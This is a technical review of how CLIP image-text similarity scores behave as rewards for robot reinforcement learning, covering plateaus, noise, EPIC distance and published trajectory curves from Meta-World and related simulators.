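# How CLIP image-text similarity changes along robot task trajectories

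## What the CLIP score is and what a useful reward curve would look like

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a sentence, and the two lists are similar when the sentence describes the image. Robotics researchers have used this similarity as a reward for robots that learn by trial and error. The reward at each moment is the similarity between the current camera image and a sentence describing the finished task.

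How well CLIP similarity works as a reward depends on how it changes over the course of the task. A common complaint is that it stays flat or fluctuates for most of the task and rises only once the scene looks like a typical photograph of the result. Checking this requires a few reinforcement learning terms, one formula, and some care in reading published graphs.

### Rewards for opening a drawer

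Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly receives the current state of the arm and drawer, picks an action such as a small movement of the gripper, and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and the sequence of states and actions in one attempt is a trajectory. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A trajectory in which a policy or a person opens the drawer is called an expert trajectory, or in some papers an "oracle trajectory".

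The easiest reward to write is a sparse one, such as 1 when the drawer is open and 0 the rest of the time. It is hard to learn from because an untrained arm moving near the cabinet gets 0 at every step, so the reward doesn't show which movements came closer to opening the drawer. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, trained a standard learning algorithm with sparse rewards for a million steps on each of ten simulated tasks. The algorithm's average success rate over five training runs was 20% for opening a drawer and zero for pressing a button from above.

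A dense reward gives the agent feedback at every step. For the drawer, it might combine the gripper's distance from the handle with how far the drawer has opened. Agents usually learn faster this way, but a person has to write a new formula for each task and can easily get it wrong. In one benchmark task, an arm sweeps a cube into a hole, but the benchmark's own reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which the task does not require. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) suspect that this term is why agents guided by that reward did worse than agents guided by a one-line description of the goal. A formula for cloth is even harder to write because it has to track many separate points on the fabric. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) identifies the need for a separate reward function for each goal as one of the main limits on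 building agents that can do many things.

### The score itself

CLIP offers a dense reward that nobody has to write. Its image encoder, in the common version named ViT-B/32, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs a vector of 512 numbers. The text encoder outputs a vector of the same length for a sentence. OpenAI trained the two together with a contrastive loss, which pushes an image's similarity to its own caption above its similarity to other captions. For a camera frame $o_t$ at time $t$ and a goal sentence $l$, the CLIP score is

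$$
\text{CLIP score}(o_t, l) = \frac{f_I(o_t) \cdot f_T(l)}{\lVert f_I(o_t) \rVert \, \lVert f_T(l) \rVert}
$$

where $f_I$ is the image encoder and $f_T$ the text encoder. The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; the bottom line divides out their lengths. What remains is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use this quantity as the reward, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, gives the same definition. The sentence needs encoding only once. After that each step costs one pass through the image encoder, about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor in the measurements of Zhang, Alchaer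 and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*.

The formula uses a single frame, without earlier frames, actions or measurements of the drawer. The sentence usually describes the end state. Wang and colleagues use "The drawer is opened." and Zhang and colleagues use "The cabinet drawer is fully open". The score therefore measures how much the current frame resembles a finished task, and a half-open drawer need not score halfway between a closed one and a fully open one.

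The method is still appealing because one sentence replaces a hand-written reward, even for goals that are hard to code. Rocamonde and colleagues used the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling", the first they tried, to specify a reward for a simulated humanoid whose simulator provides none for kneeling. The method remains a standard baseline. *CoRe* (2026) includes it in comparisons on five tasks with a real UR5 arm, including drawer opening.

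Baumli and colleagues use the CLIP score to produce a sparse reward instead of a dense one. They compare each frame with several goal sentences, convert the similarities into probabilities, and give a reward of 1 only when the probability of the right goal passes a threshold. This requires CLIP only to separate finished states from unfinished ones. A dense reward also requires the score to rank the unfinished states by progress.

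### Plateaus, jumps and spurious fluctuations

A similarity curve plots the CLIP score against the time step or some measured quantity. Judging the curve requires an independent physical measure of task progress. For the drawer, Wang and colleagues use how far it has opened.

A useful curve would rise with task progress, change smoothly between neighbouring states, and peak at success. Researchers with quite different methods use roughly this standard. Wang and colleagues expect an ideal reward to increase along an expert trajectory, and Zhang and colleagues test whether the score rises from one stage of completion to the next. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) treat near-linear, monotonic curves as the sign of a well-structured model.

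Curves can fall short of it in several ways:

- A **plateau** is a stretch where the score hardly changes while task progress rises. The arm pulls, the drawer moves and the reward stays put, which leaves the agent with something close to a sparse reward.
- A **jump** is a large rise in the score over a small part of the task.
- A **spurious fluctuation** is a rise or fall that matches no change in task progress, caused perhaps by the gripper covering part of the drawer front. If the rise is high enough, the agent does better to stay there than to finish.

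The following scores are invented, but they show how the patterns look in numbers.

| Drawer pulled out | Useful curve | Plateau, then jump | Spurious fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 5 cm | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10 cm | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 15 cm | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 20 cm (open) | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In the last column an agent that maximises the score would open the drawer 5 cm and stop.

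A flat stretch of the curve is not a plateau if task progress is also flat. While the gripper is still moving towards the handle, for example, the drawer has not moved, so progress by this measure is zero. A flat score doesn't help the agent find the handle, but that is a different fault. Wang and colleagues largely avoid this ambiguity in their Meta-World tasks by starting the gripper close to the object and making the robot transparent in the images that CLIP receives. Their curves therefore show how the score responds to the drawer, but show little about how it responds to the gripper's approach.

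A reward can be useful without fully meeting this standard. The reward that Wang and colleagues learn with their own method, which asks a larger model to compare pairs of images, is noisy and has many local dips. It still peaks where progress is greatest in two of the three tasks they plot, and agents trained on it learn to do the tasks. A ragged curve is a reason to doubt a reward, but only training an agent on it can show whether it works.

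### How to read the published curves

Absolute CLIP scores look low even when the image and text match well. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which uses CLIP to grade image captions, reports never observing a negative cosine and generally finding values between about 0 and 0.4. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports that image-caption pairs from four widely used datasets cluster around 30. This is the cosine divided by CLIP's temperature, a training constant of about 0.01 in the released models, so the cosine itself is about 0.3. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) explains that matching pairs score higher than mismatched ones but stay far from 1 because training leaves images and sentences in separate regions of the shared space. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't indicate failure, and the score may change by only a few hundredths over a whole manipulation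 task.

Many papers rescale the cosine similarity. Hessel and colleagues multiply it by 2.5 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1. *Faster Diffusion* (2023), a paper on image generation, notes that some authors therefore report values around 0.75 where others would report 0.3. Multiplying a curve by a constant is harmless as long as the reader knows about it.

Stretching each curve to fill the axis is more treacherous. The usual recipe is

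$$
s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}
$$

which sends the lowest score on the curve to 0 and the highest to 1. Wang and colleagues normalise learned rewards and task progress to this range in order to lay one over the other. The shape survives and the size disappears. A drawer whose score climbs from 0.22 to 0.26 gives the same picture as one whose score climbs from 0.240 to 0.242, although in the second case a slight change of lighting might move the score by as much as the entire task does. A learning algorithm can scale a small reward up, but it scales up the noise by the same factor.

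The size of a change in the score also matters when researchers add the score to a sparse reward. Fu and colleagues give the similarity term a weight of 0.05, so a rise of 0.04 in similarity adds 0.002 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for success.

Ma and colleagues plot cost, which is the negative of the cosine similarity, so a good curve on their graphs slopes downwards and a bump shows a drop in similarity. In one of their examples, a robot puts a hat on a bottle, and the cost rises midway, when the robot lifts the hat higher than it needs to. Their graphs have one line for a goal sentence and another for a goal picture, and only the sentence line is comparable with the CLIP score.

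Finally, the plotted quantity may not be the plain CLIP score. Fu and colleagues define their reward with CLIP's encoders, but the curve they show for an expert pressing a button comes from LIV, which Ma and colleagues made by further training CLIP on kitchen videos. Zhang and colleagues use CLIP itself but plot 0.7 times the CLIP score minus 0.3 times the similarity between the current frame and the first frame of the attempt. At the start, the two frames are identical, so their similarity is 1 and the full 0.3 is subtracted. Any visible change to the scene reduces that subtraction, so part of the curve's rise may come from the picture looking different, whether or not the drawer has opened further.

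### Simulators and kinds of evidence

Most of the measurements come from simulation, where the software knows exactly how far a drawer has moved and can supply task progress alongside each image. Four environments recur:

- **Meta-World** has a simulated Sawyer arm perform short tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer or closing a window.
- **FrankaKitchen** puts a Franka arm in a mock kitchen with cabinets and appliances.
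- **ManiSkill** covers manipulation from cabinet drawers to inserting a peg in a hole, and also includes a four-legged robot that walks to a target.
- **The MuJoCo humanoid** is a jointed human figure in the MuJoCo physics engine, which researchers use for poses and locomotion.

All of them produce computer graphics, whereas CLIP learned from pictures on the web.

In the most controlled experiments, researchers change one state variable, such as the angle of a pole, to see whether the score changes with it and what shape the curve takes. Scoring every frame of successful attempts shows whether the score tracks a robot's progress through a whole task. A few curves can be unrepresentative, so some researchers score frames from known stages of completion and count how often the scores put them in the right order. Training an agent on the score shows whether the signal is good enough to learn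 from and, if not, where the agent ends up. Retraining CLIP with a different objective helps distinguish the effect of learning from captions from the limits of the network and the images.

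## Scores measured while one state variable is varied

In October 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the CLIP score against a single state variable in CartPole and MountainCar, two standard reinforcement learning tasks. For each task, they varied the state variable over its range and compared every image with the same sentence.

### CartPole and MountainCar

In CartPole, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state variable is the pole's angle, with 0 for upright, and the goal sentence is "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". In MountainCar, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The state variable is the car's horizontal position, with the goal at about 0.5, and the goal sentence is "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". Rocamonde and colleagues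 rendered MountainCar both with the benchmark's plain graphics and with textures that make the mountain and the car look more realistic.

The CartPole curve peaks when the pole is upright and is well shaped around that point. The plain MountainCar curve peaks roughly where it should, but the rest of it is so badly shaped that Rocamonde and colleagues expected an agent to struggle with it. The textured version has a well-shaped curve once they add goal-baseline regularization, an adjustment that uses a second sentence. When the regularization is strong, the curve resembles the slope of the hill.

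A hill-shaped curve suits this task. The car's engine is too weak to drive it straight up to the flag, so the car has to back up the opposite slope first to gather speed. A score that follows the height of the ground rewards that detour, which a score rising steadily from left to right would penalise. A successful car crosses the valley more than once, so even a score that varies smoothly with position in a sweep would go up and down over time along a trajectory.

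Rocamonde and colleagues then trained agents for 3 million steps in each environment. The agents reached 100% success in CartPole and in textured MountainCar for most strengths of the adjustment, and failed in plain MountainCar. The shape of the curve predicted whether training succeeded in all three environments, though this is a small sample.

Both benchmarks normally end an attempt early, when the pole falls or the car reaches the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues removed these endings because they reveal the task. If attempts end when the pole falls, any positive reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up. They describe replacing the endings with a negative reward for dropping the pole and a positive one for reaching the goal, but they don't specify whether the agents trained on CLIP scores also received these rewards. If they did, the two successes are partly due to a hand-written reward.

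The effect of the textures is also hard to interpret. Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that realistic pictures work better because they are closer to CLIP's training data. But the new textures also change colours and contrast, including how clearly the car stands out from the hill, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects from realism. They also don't say which CLIP model produced the curves, although model size made a large difference in their humanoid experiments.

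### Goal-baseline regularization

The adjustment needs a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "pole and cart" or "a car in the mountain". Let $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be CLIP's vectors for the goal and baseline sentences, and $\mathbf{s}$ its vector for the current image, all scaled to length 1. Let $L$ be the straight line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The adjusted reward is

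$$
R_\alpha = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \bigr\rVert^2
$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to $\mathbf{s}$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the image vector slides towards that point before the formula measures its distance from the goal.

Geometrically, the gap between the image and the goal has a part along the line, of length $a$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $n$. The formula then becomes

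$$
R_\alpha = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(a^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 n^2\bigr)
$$

At $\alpha = 0$ both parts count in full, and because the vectors have length 1, the reward equals the plain CLIP score. At $\alpha = 1$ the sideways part drops out, leaving only the position along the line. That position depends on the image only through $\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{g} - \mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{b}$, which measures how much better the goal sentence fits the image than the baseline sentence does. The reward rises with this difference until the projected image reaches $\mathbf{g}$.

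Suppose a shadow raises an image's similarity to "a car in the mountain" and to the goal sentence by 0.02 each. The plain score rises by 0.02 although the car hasn't moved, but at $\alpha = 1$ the two increases cancel. The part of the image-goal distance perpendicular to the line between the two sentence embeddings is also large. If the image and goal have a cosine of 0.3, the squared distance between them is 1.4. If the two sentences have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and are equally similar to the image, only 0.1 of that 1.4 lies along the line. The other 1.3 is perpendicular to it and can change for reasons unrelated to the goal.

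The projection can also discard useful information, since the direction from one sentence to the other may not capture everything that matters. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune, and found that most intermediate values did better than 0 or 1. The direction also depends on how the sentences are worded. Their goal sentence for MountainCar mentions a yellow flag and the baseline sentence doesn't, but the flag is in the picture wherever the car is, so part of the direction is unrelated to the car's progress. Nor can the adjustment create a ranking that CLIP lacks. If the difference between the image's similarity to the goal sentence and its similarity to the baseline sentence stays the same as the car climbs, the fully adjusted curve is flat.

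### EPIC distance

A numerical measure is useful alongside a plot. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on either.

Two reward functions can differ at every step and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling all rewards changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does adding a potential-based term, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which pays the agent for the change in some score $\Phi$ as it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, with $\gamma$ as the discount on later rewards. EPIC removes both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward function $R$ to a standard form,

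$$
C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]
$$

where the average runs over randomly drawn states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. It then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

$$
D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}
$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none, and 1 for two rewards that are exact opposites.

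The CLIP score depends only on the state the agent arrives in, so the average that EPIC adds when it converts the score to standard form is a constant. Adding a constant does not change a correlation. EPIC therefore depends only on the ordinary correlation between the CLIP score and the true reward.

Rocamonde and colleagues use a yes-or-no true reward, 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else. Let $p$ be the share of goal states in the sample, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the CLIP score, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ its average over goal states and over all other states. As their proof shows, the correlation is

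$$
\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1 - m_0)
$$

Shuffling the scores among the unfinished states does not change the EPIC distance, because $p$, $\sigma$ and both averages in the formula stay the same.

The three invented drawer curves from the previous section show how much this matters. The table gives each curve's EPIC distance to two true rewards, one for whether the drawer is open and one for how many centimetres it has moved. These distances assume that the five positions are equally common and that only 20 cm counts as open.

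| Scores at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm | Distance to the yes-or-no reward | Distance to centimetres opened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 (steady rise) | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 0.26 (plateau, then jump) | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.22, 0.25, 0.21, 0.24, 0.23 (spurious fluctuation) | 0.71 | 0.67 |

EPIC gives the plateau and jump a perfect result against the yes-or-no reward, and gives the steady rise a worse one, even though the steady rise is far easier to learn from. EPIC is meant to compare which behaviour two rewards favour in the end, not how easily an agent can discover that behaviour. The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove has the same limit. It bounds how much an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward, and assumes that the agent has already found that policy. EPIC also has a weakness in what it guarantees about final behaviour. *STARC*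 (2023), a later paper on comparing reward functions, proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance need not imply a small loss relative to the best and worst results possible in the task.

Rocamonde and colleagues report a high correlation between CLIP scores and true rewards in CartPole and MountainCar, which is evidence that CLIP separates finished states from unfinished ones. The plots provide the evidence about the shape of the score curve as the state variable changes.

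Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, measured EPIC distance against dense true rewards, which does test the ranking of unfinished states. The distances were 0.43 in CartPole and 0.31 in MountainCar, equivalent to correlations of about 0.63 and 0.81. These correlations probably overstate how well CLIP does without further training, because Koussios and colleagues had first trained the model to predict the true reward until agents could roughly solve each task. The CartPole figure is also hard to relate to a sweep over angle, because the true reward they list for that task penalises the pole's angular velocity, which a single frame doesn't show.

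### Newer encoders and busier scenes

Koussios and colleagues also trained agents on an unmodified CLIP model, a ViT-B-16 with 86 million parameters, using the same goal sentences as Rocamonde and colleagues. These agents failed to learn CartPole. The failure is surprising because CartPole had the best-behaved curve of 2023, but Koussios and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and a different simulator, whose images look different. Without a plot of the score against the pole's angle, we can't tell whether the agents failed because of a worse curve or worse training.

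They repeated the CartPole experiment with SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, two image-text models from 2025. They again trained each model on the true reward first, and they published learning curves instead of scores by angle. The results therefore don't show whether a newer encoder gives a better curve of score against angle without extra training. For a robot arm that has to reach a target, they did map the score over a range of positions, using a model that had already learned from the true reward. The map became more accurate after a further round of training.

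The advantage of sweeps over recordings of whole attempts is that any change in the score must come from the one variable, and the curve covers states that a competent agent never visits. But CartPole and MountainCar are toy scenes where that variable accounts for nearly everything that changes in the image. When a robot opens a drawer, the arm also moves, the gripper hides the handle, and most of the cabinet looks the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in their simulated tasks, where large visible changes gave steadily rising curves and small or partly hidden objects gave noisier ones. CartPole is also easier because attempts normally begin with the pole almost upright, so the agent starts close to the peak and doesn't need a useful slope far from the goal.

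Sweeps with ordinary objects show that the score also responds to changes the sentence doesn't mention. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus, each through a full rotation on a turntable. They scored the photographs with CLIP ViT-B/32 against ten descriptions per animal, such as "toy elephant". The descriptions fit equally well at every angle, but the scores rose and fell with the rotation. The stegosaurus scored highest from the side and lowest from the front and back. The correct animal still scored above the other two at every angle.

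Penzel and Denzler then rotated a computer model of a frog around three axes, one degree at a time. The score fell most when the frog was upside down, which is rare in photographs of animals. Around that axis, the score changed by an average of 0.0016 per step. Twenty-five such steps in the same direction would equal the 0.04 increase measured over the whole opening of the drawer whose score rises steadily.

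Moving the camera can have a similar effect. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) tests CLIP on 360-degree panoramas, where shifting the image sideways only changes where it begins. For three sizes of CLIP model, the score stayed within a preset stability limit when the image was shifted by one eighth of its width in either direction. For shifts between a quarter and three quarters of the width, the tests could not confirm that the score stayed within the limit. The reward for a robot that turns an object in its gripper, or carries a camera on its wrist, could therefore change considerably with no change in task progress.

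## Frame-by-frame curves along successful manipulation attempts

To see how the score changes over a task, researchers record a successful attempt, score every frame against the goal sentence, and plot the scores in order. Six papers from 2023 to 2026 include such curves for CLIP or models built on it.

All six papers describe CLIP scores that follow progress poorly, and most call them noisy. In one task, the score often falls as the robot gets close to finishing. If the usual complaint about CLIP is right, the scores should stay flat or fluctuate for most of the attempt and jump at the end, but none of the papers describes such a jump.

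### Kitchen and robot videos

The earliest curves date from 2023 and are the only ones from real footage. Ma and colleagues used EpicKitchen, a collection of captioned videos that people filmed with head-mounted cameras while doing kitchen chores. They plotted curves for LIV and plain CLIP on six clips. Three, captioned "open cabinet", "open door" and "open microwave", came from LIV's training videos, and three with the same captions came from videos kept out of training. The split makes no difference to CLIP, which they had not trained on either set.

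These clips don't include a measurement of how far each door has opened, so position in the clip must serve as a proxy for task progress. Ma and colleagues conclude that LIV's ability to reward progress is "largely absent" in CLIP. That wording doesn't specify whether CLIP's curves are flat, noisy or falling.

The second line on each graph uses the last frame of the clip as its goal image. It always ends at its best possible value because the last frame has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, so a late rise in similarity on this line is not evidence that CLIP recognises an open cabinet.

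Ma and colleagues also scored videos of a real household robot and found CLIP's sentence curves much noisier than LIV's. The choice of videos favours LIV, because they plotted CLIP's curves only for videos they present as LIV's successes. They show LIV's failures separately, without CLIP curves, and suggest limited network capacity and unfamiliar camera angles, robots and commands as causes. The comparison therefore shows that CLIP does worse on videos where LIV does well, but not how often it does worse in general.

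A more demanding test in the same appendix uses untrimmed videos in which the robot performs two opposite actions, such as opening a fridge and then closing it. If the sentence describes the first action, the score should rise until the middle of the video and then fall. LIV's curve for the sentence goal ran opposite to its curve for the picture goal, as it should when the two goals are opposites. In an ordinary successful attempt, time and progress increase together, so a score that only drifts upwards with time looks like a good reward. A video with opposite actions distinguishes progress from elapsed time, but Ma and colleagues report this test only for LIV.

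### Simulated tasks with and without the arm

In 2024, Fu and colleagues plotted the score for an expert trajectory in Meta-World's button-pressing task, using the sentence "press a button from the top". They also plotted the distance between the gripper and the goal, which covers the approach to the button as well. They found that the score reflected some aspects of the task but did not always track progress well.

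This curve comes from LIV, so it is limited evidence about plain CLIP, which might do better or worse on the same frames. Ma and colleagues had already found that LIV, before any training on simulated images, tracked progress towards a goal image in FrankaKitchen but not towards a goal sentence. A poor sentence curve in another simulator therefore reflects a known weakness of LIV.

Wang and colleagues did use plain CLIP. They also tested BLIP-2, an image-text model from 2023 that joins an image encoder to a large language model. Their three Meta-World tasks each have a goal sentence and a physical measure of progress:

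| Task | Goal sentence | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer | "The drawer is opened." | Distance the drawer has moved |
| Soccer | "The soccer ball is in the goal." | Closeness of the ball to the goal |
| Sweep Into | "The green cube is in the hole." | Closeness of the cube to the hole |

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP and BLIP-2 scores were "generally noisy" along an expert trajectory in each task. They had made the robot transparent before scoring the images, so the moving arm can't be the only source of the noise. If the camera and lighting stay fixed, frames without the arm differ only in the object, so the scores must be fluctuating in response to the drawer, ball or cube itself. BLIP-2's scores were noisy too, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to CLIP's weights.

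Wang and colleagues did not test which properties of the objects cause the fluctuations. Rotation is one possible cause for the ball, which may turn as it rolls. Penzel and Denzler found that turning a toy animal changed the CLIP score in their photographs. Rotation can't explain the fluctuations for a drawer that slides straight out.

"Noise" is also a slightly misleading word here, because the encoders give the same score every time they process the same frame. A bump in the curve is a fixed feature of the reward, and averaging repeated measurements of that frame would not remove it.

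CLIP's curve looks less smooth in the graphs partly because Wang and colleagues averaged the reward from their own method over three separately trained models, while CLIP's curve comes from one fixed model. Averaging smooths out differences between models, though it would not by itself make a reward follow progress. Wang and colleagues also trained their models on images from the task, but CLIP had no such training.

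### Curves from 2025 and 2026

In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) scored an expert trajectory for opening a door in Meta-World against the sentence "Open a door with a revolving joint." They judged progress from the accompanying images and described the reward as reflecting partial progress but noisy and poorly aligned. Like Fu and colleagues, they started from LIV.

Their sentence gives an instruction and does not describe a finished state. A picture of a closed door with a gripper on the handle fits "Open a door" about as well as a picture of an open one. "Press a button from the top" has the same problem. Because an instruction doesn't clearly specify what the goal looks like, its curve is a poor test of whether the score jumps when the scene looks the way the goal typically does. The sentences Wang and colleagues used suit this test better.

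Ghosh and colleagues also averaged the score over five expert trajectories each for opening a door and closing a drawer, before and after adapting the model with human feedback. The adapted score was higher towards the end of the attempts and had no abrupt drops, which implies that the original score was lower near success and did drop abruptly. Averaging smooths out fluctuations that occur at different times in different attempts, so a drop that remains in the average probably recurs across several of them. If the attempts finish at different times, averaging can also turn a sharp jump at the end of each one into a gradual slope.

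*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used plain CLIP to score expert trajectories for the same three Meta-World tasks as Wang and colleagues, and found the scores generally noisy and poorly aligned with progress. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result but is not fully independent of it, because Luu and colleagues used the same implementation of the CLIP score and the same three goal sentences, and also removed the robot from the images.

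Luu and colleagues' other curves come from ALFRED, a simulator in which a robot moves around a house and follows written instructions. They used four types of kitchen task: picking up an object, putting it somewhere, cooling it in the fridge and cleaning it under the tap. The camera is on the robot, so the entire image can change when the robot turns on the spot. They report that their own reward was smoother and more consistent than the alternatives, which included CLIP, but they don't describe CLIP's ALFRED curves separately.

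Scores that depend on a single frame are unsuitable for some of these tasks. One instruction asks the robot to open the fridge, put a tomato inside, close the door, open it again, take the tomato out and close the door. The robot starts and ends in nearly the same position, holding a tomato in front of a closed fridge. If the first and last frames look the same, they get the same score, however well the model matches images with text.

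When the task is to pick up an object, progress can stay flat until the end. In one example, the robot picks up a mug from a coffee maker by turning, moving forward eight times, turning back, looking down and taking the mug. The mug doesn't move until the twelfth and last action, so a score that stayed flat for eleven actions and then jumped would accurately match the mug's position.

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several scores, including those of LIV and of Fu and colleagues' retrained version, along an expert trajectory in the same Meta-World button task. They report that the scores fluctuate too much to show the overall trend and often oscillate or drop as the robot approaches the goal. In another comparison using expert trajectories, they describe the raw CLIP score as volatile and often decreasing near the goal.

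Zhou and colleagues plot Meta-World's own dense reward as a sign of progress, on a different scale and only to show the general trend. Wang and colleagues avoided using this reward to measure progress because its designers had shaped it to help agents learn. A mismatch with the dense reward is therefore weaker evidence than a mismatch with the button's measured position, though a score that falls as the robot nears the button is a fault by either measure.

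### How a score can fall near the goal

Zhou and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the drops. Write the image vector before scaling as $S + N$, where $S$ changes with task progress and $N$ contains everything else in the picture. Suppose that $N$ is at right angles to both $S$ and the sentence vector $l$. The score is then

$$
\cos(S+N,\, l) = \frac{S \cdot l}{\lVert l \rVert \sqrt{\lVert S \rVert^2 + \lVert N \rVert^2}}
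$$

Progress raises the numerator, but if the irrelevant part $N$ grows at the same time, the denominator grows too, and the score can fall. For example, suppose the sentence vector has length 1, $S \cdot l$ rises from 0.25 to 0.26, and the length of the image vector rises from 1.00 to 1.05. The score falls from 0.25 to about 0.248, although the part of the image vector that tracks the task has moved in the right direction.

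The derivation shows that such drops can happen, but confirming that they happened in the button task would require measuring $S$ and $N$ frame by frame. The derivation also assumes a positive score, because a larger $N$ raises a negative cosine towards zero. Zhou and colleagues report that the reward in their button-press graph stays negative even for LIV and for Fu and colleagues' version, so growth in $N$ can't explain drops in those two curves. It could still explain drops for plain CLIP, whose cosines are usually positive.

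They also treat the negative sign as a symptom of poor alignment between images and text. For training an agent, the sign matters less than the curve's shape. If every attempt lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes all totals equally and leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Sorting the curves

The table sorts the curves by their authors' own descriptions.

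| Study | Tasks | Model | General shape | Near the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Kitchen clips, robot videos | CLIP | Little usable progress; noisy on robot videos | No jump described |
| Fu and colleagues | Button press | LIV | Partly follows the task | No jump described |
| Wang and colleagues | Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into | CLIP, BLIP-2 | Noisy | No jump described |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Door open, drawer close | LIV | Noisy, with partial progress | Lower than after adaptation; drops implied |
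| Luu and colleagues | Three Meta-World and four ALFRED task types | CLIP | Noisy in Meta-World; less smooth than their own reward in ALFRED | No jump described |
| Zhou and colleagues | Button press | CLIP, LIV and a retrained version | Oscillates | Often drops |

No study describes a plateau in CLIP's score. The only flat line that Wang and colleagues point out belongs to a different reward model, which they trained on grades from 0 to 1 that Gemini, a large model that answers questions about images, gave to pictures. In Open Drawer, this reward stayed at zero throughout the expert trajectory, probably because most of the grades had been zero.

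In the button task, Zhou and colleagues describe the opposite of the expected final jump, and the averaged LIV curves for the door and drawer seem to have had the same fault. For the other curves, the evidence against a jump is indirect. A noisy curve can still rise at the end, but the rise can't be much larger than the earlier fluctuations, or the curve would look like a flat line with a step. For example, if the score fluctuates by 0.01, a final rise of 0.04 would dominate the graph, while a rise of 0.01 would look like noise. Rescaling the curve doesn't change this, because it multiplies the fluctuations and the final rise by the same factor.

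The button is also a weak test of the idea that CLIP responds to the typical look of a finished task, because a pressed button looks much like an unpressed one and a gripper pressing from above may cover it. A cube in a hole is also partly hidden. An open drawer and a ball in a goal are more recognisable, and a ball in a goal is often photographed. If a final jump were a general property of the CLIP score, it should appear in those two tasks, but Wang et al. and Luu et al. both describe noise there instead.

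### Coarse meaning or missing progress

Researchers draw different conclusions from these curves. Fu and colleagues call the score "fuzzy", meaning that it captures the coarse meaning of a scene but gets details wrong. Their evidence includes a trained agent that moved close to a window without touching its handle. They expect larger models to reduce the problem but not remove it unless the model is trained on the task. Ma and colleagues go further and find that CLIP's scores contain little usable information about task progress.

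The two views are compatible if coarse meaning affects the level of the score and progress affects how it changes. Suppose CLIP picks up the subject of a sentence about doors, scoring 0.24 for a frame with a door and 0.18 for a frame without one. During a door-opening attempt, the door is always in view, but the score could still vary between 0.23 and 0.25 regardless of the door's angle. A curve from a single attempt can't test whether CLIP captures coarse meaning, because the coarse content of the frames never changes.

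Zhou and colleagues took images from five Meta-World tasks and scored each with the original CLIP against all five instructions. The images matched their own instructions only weakly and often scored well with instructions for other tasks. If CLIP captured even the subject of each scene, every image should have scored clearly highest with its own instruction. This is a hard test, since the tasks share the same robot and similar surroundings. But the result suggests that in Meta-World, CLIP captures even the coarse meaning less reliably than Fu and colleagues' description implies.

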